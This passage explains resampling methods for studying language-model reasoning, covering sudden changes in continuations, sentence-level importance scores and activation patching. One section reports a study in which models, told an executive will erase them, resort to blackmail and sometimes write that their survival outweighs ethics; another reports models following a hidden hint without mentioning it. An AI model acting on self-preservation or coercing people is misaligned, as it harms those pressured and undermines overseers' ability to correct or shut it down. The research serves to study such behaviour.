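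None of the responses to questions about coin flips had a sudden change, while 43% of responses to MMLU questions and 63% of responses to puzzles about the last letters of names had at least one. The method detects changes only along the response it starts from, so a response without a sudden change may still have had alternatives that would have led to a different outcome.

With 30 continuations per token, it can be hard to tell a real change from noise. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) collected 200 continuations per position from two small models on 100 questions, and 1,000 per position on two of those questions. With more continuations, most of the fluctuations disappeared and a few sharp changes remained. The noise was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of continuations, as sampling theory predicts, so halving it takes four times as many.

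They also developed a method that needs fewer samples. It averages neighbouring positions but stops at any apparent jump. With 30 continuations at every fourth token, it was about as accurate as raw data with 3.3 times as many. It had no advantage at the largest jumps, though, and sampling only every sixteenth token largely missed them. A sensible procedure would use this method to find candidate jumps and then sample heavily on either side of each.

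### Sentences that steer the reasoning

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied longer reasoning one sentence at a time. They chose ten maths problems that a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect response to each. The responses averaged 144 sentences. From each sentence, they sampled 100 continuations and compared the final answers with and without it:

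importance = Σ_a P_without(a) × log(P_without(a) / P_with(a))

The sum covers every possible final answer a. In the example where the failure rate rises from 5% to 60%, the importance is 0.05 × log(0.05/0.60) + 0.95 × log(0.95/0.40), or about 0.70. For the "without" condition, the researchers used only continuations that began with a sentence with a different meaning, since a paraphrase would keep the same idea.

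In one problem, the model had to work out how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. It started with 20, counting four binary digits for each base-16 digit, and its chance of ending with the right answer, 19, declined over several sentences. Sentence 13 introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and the chance of success rose sharply. An older method, which makes the model answer immediately after each sentence, did not detect the importance of sentence 13 because the model had not yet done the calculation.

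Across the twenty responses, sentences that made plans or expressed doubt mattered more on average than those that did calculations. This seems plausible, since a plan largely determines which calculations follow. But the evidence comes from ten problems chosen for their mixed results, and the researchers did not formally examine how the model corrects its own errors. They also blocked the model's attention to each sentence and measured the effect on later ones. The results agreed only weakly with those from resampling (average rank correlation 0.20).

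### Reasons that make little difference

A model may correct itself by returning to an idea after a researcher removes it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by resampling repeatedly until the idea stayed out of the rest of the response. Its main test was a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant reads in company emails that an executive is about to erase it and is having an affair. The researchers took 20 responses that ended in blackmail from each of four models and sampled 100 continuations per sentence.

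Some responses included statements about self-preservation, for example that the model's survival mattered more than ethics. These were the easiest kind of sentence to remove, and removing them had almost no effect, with an importance of about 0.001 to 0.003. For a behaviour with two outcomes and a 50% rate, an importance of that size would correspond to a change of two to four percentage points. Removing sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

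Macar and colleagues don't take this as proof that self-preservation plays no role, because a model may represent a motive without writing it down. The threat of erasure was also in the prompt throughout, so it could have influenced the model whether or not a later sentence mentioned it. Testing that would require changing the prompt.

Macar and colleagues also compared ways of changing the reasoning. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had little effect on average, as did sentences borrowed from other responses. Sentences with a similar purpose that the model had produced at that point in its reasoning had larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. They conclude that artificial edits can understate the influence of reasoning. The model's own sentences may also have been more specific to the situation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a sentence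 sounding natural.

Some outcomes have no turning point. In another experiment, a model answered multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong option. Macar and colleagues chose 40 responses that followed the hint without mentioning it, and copied progressively longer portions of each response's reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The chance of the wrong answer usually rose gradually as they copied more sentences, so a search for a single sentence that caused a large jump would have found little.

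### Changing activations at a turning point

Resampling shows which text changes the outcome, but not how the model computes that change. The 2024 study of forking tokens suggests patching activations at the tokens where paths diverge, which would combine patching with resampling. In the example where one sentence raises the failure rate from 5% to 60%, a researcher could look for a feature that the sentence activates, reduce its activation to the level usual after other sentences, and sample another hundred continuations. If the failure rate fell to about 5%, and an equally large change in a random direction left it near 60%, most of the sentence's effect would probably come through that feature. If the rate stayed at 60%, the feature might be irrelevant, or another feature might produce the same effect.

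Explaining why the model writes the sentence 5% of the time would require a different experiment, in which the researcher changes the activations just before the sentence and measures whether it becomes more or less common.
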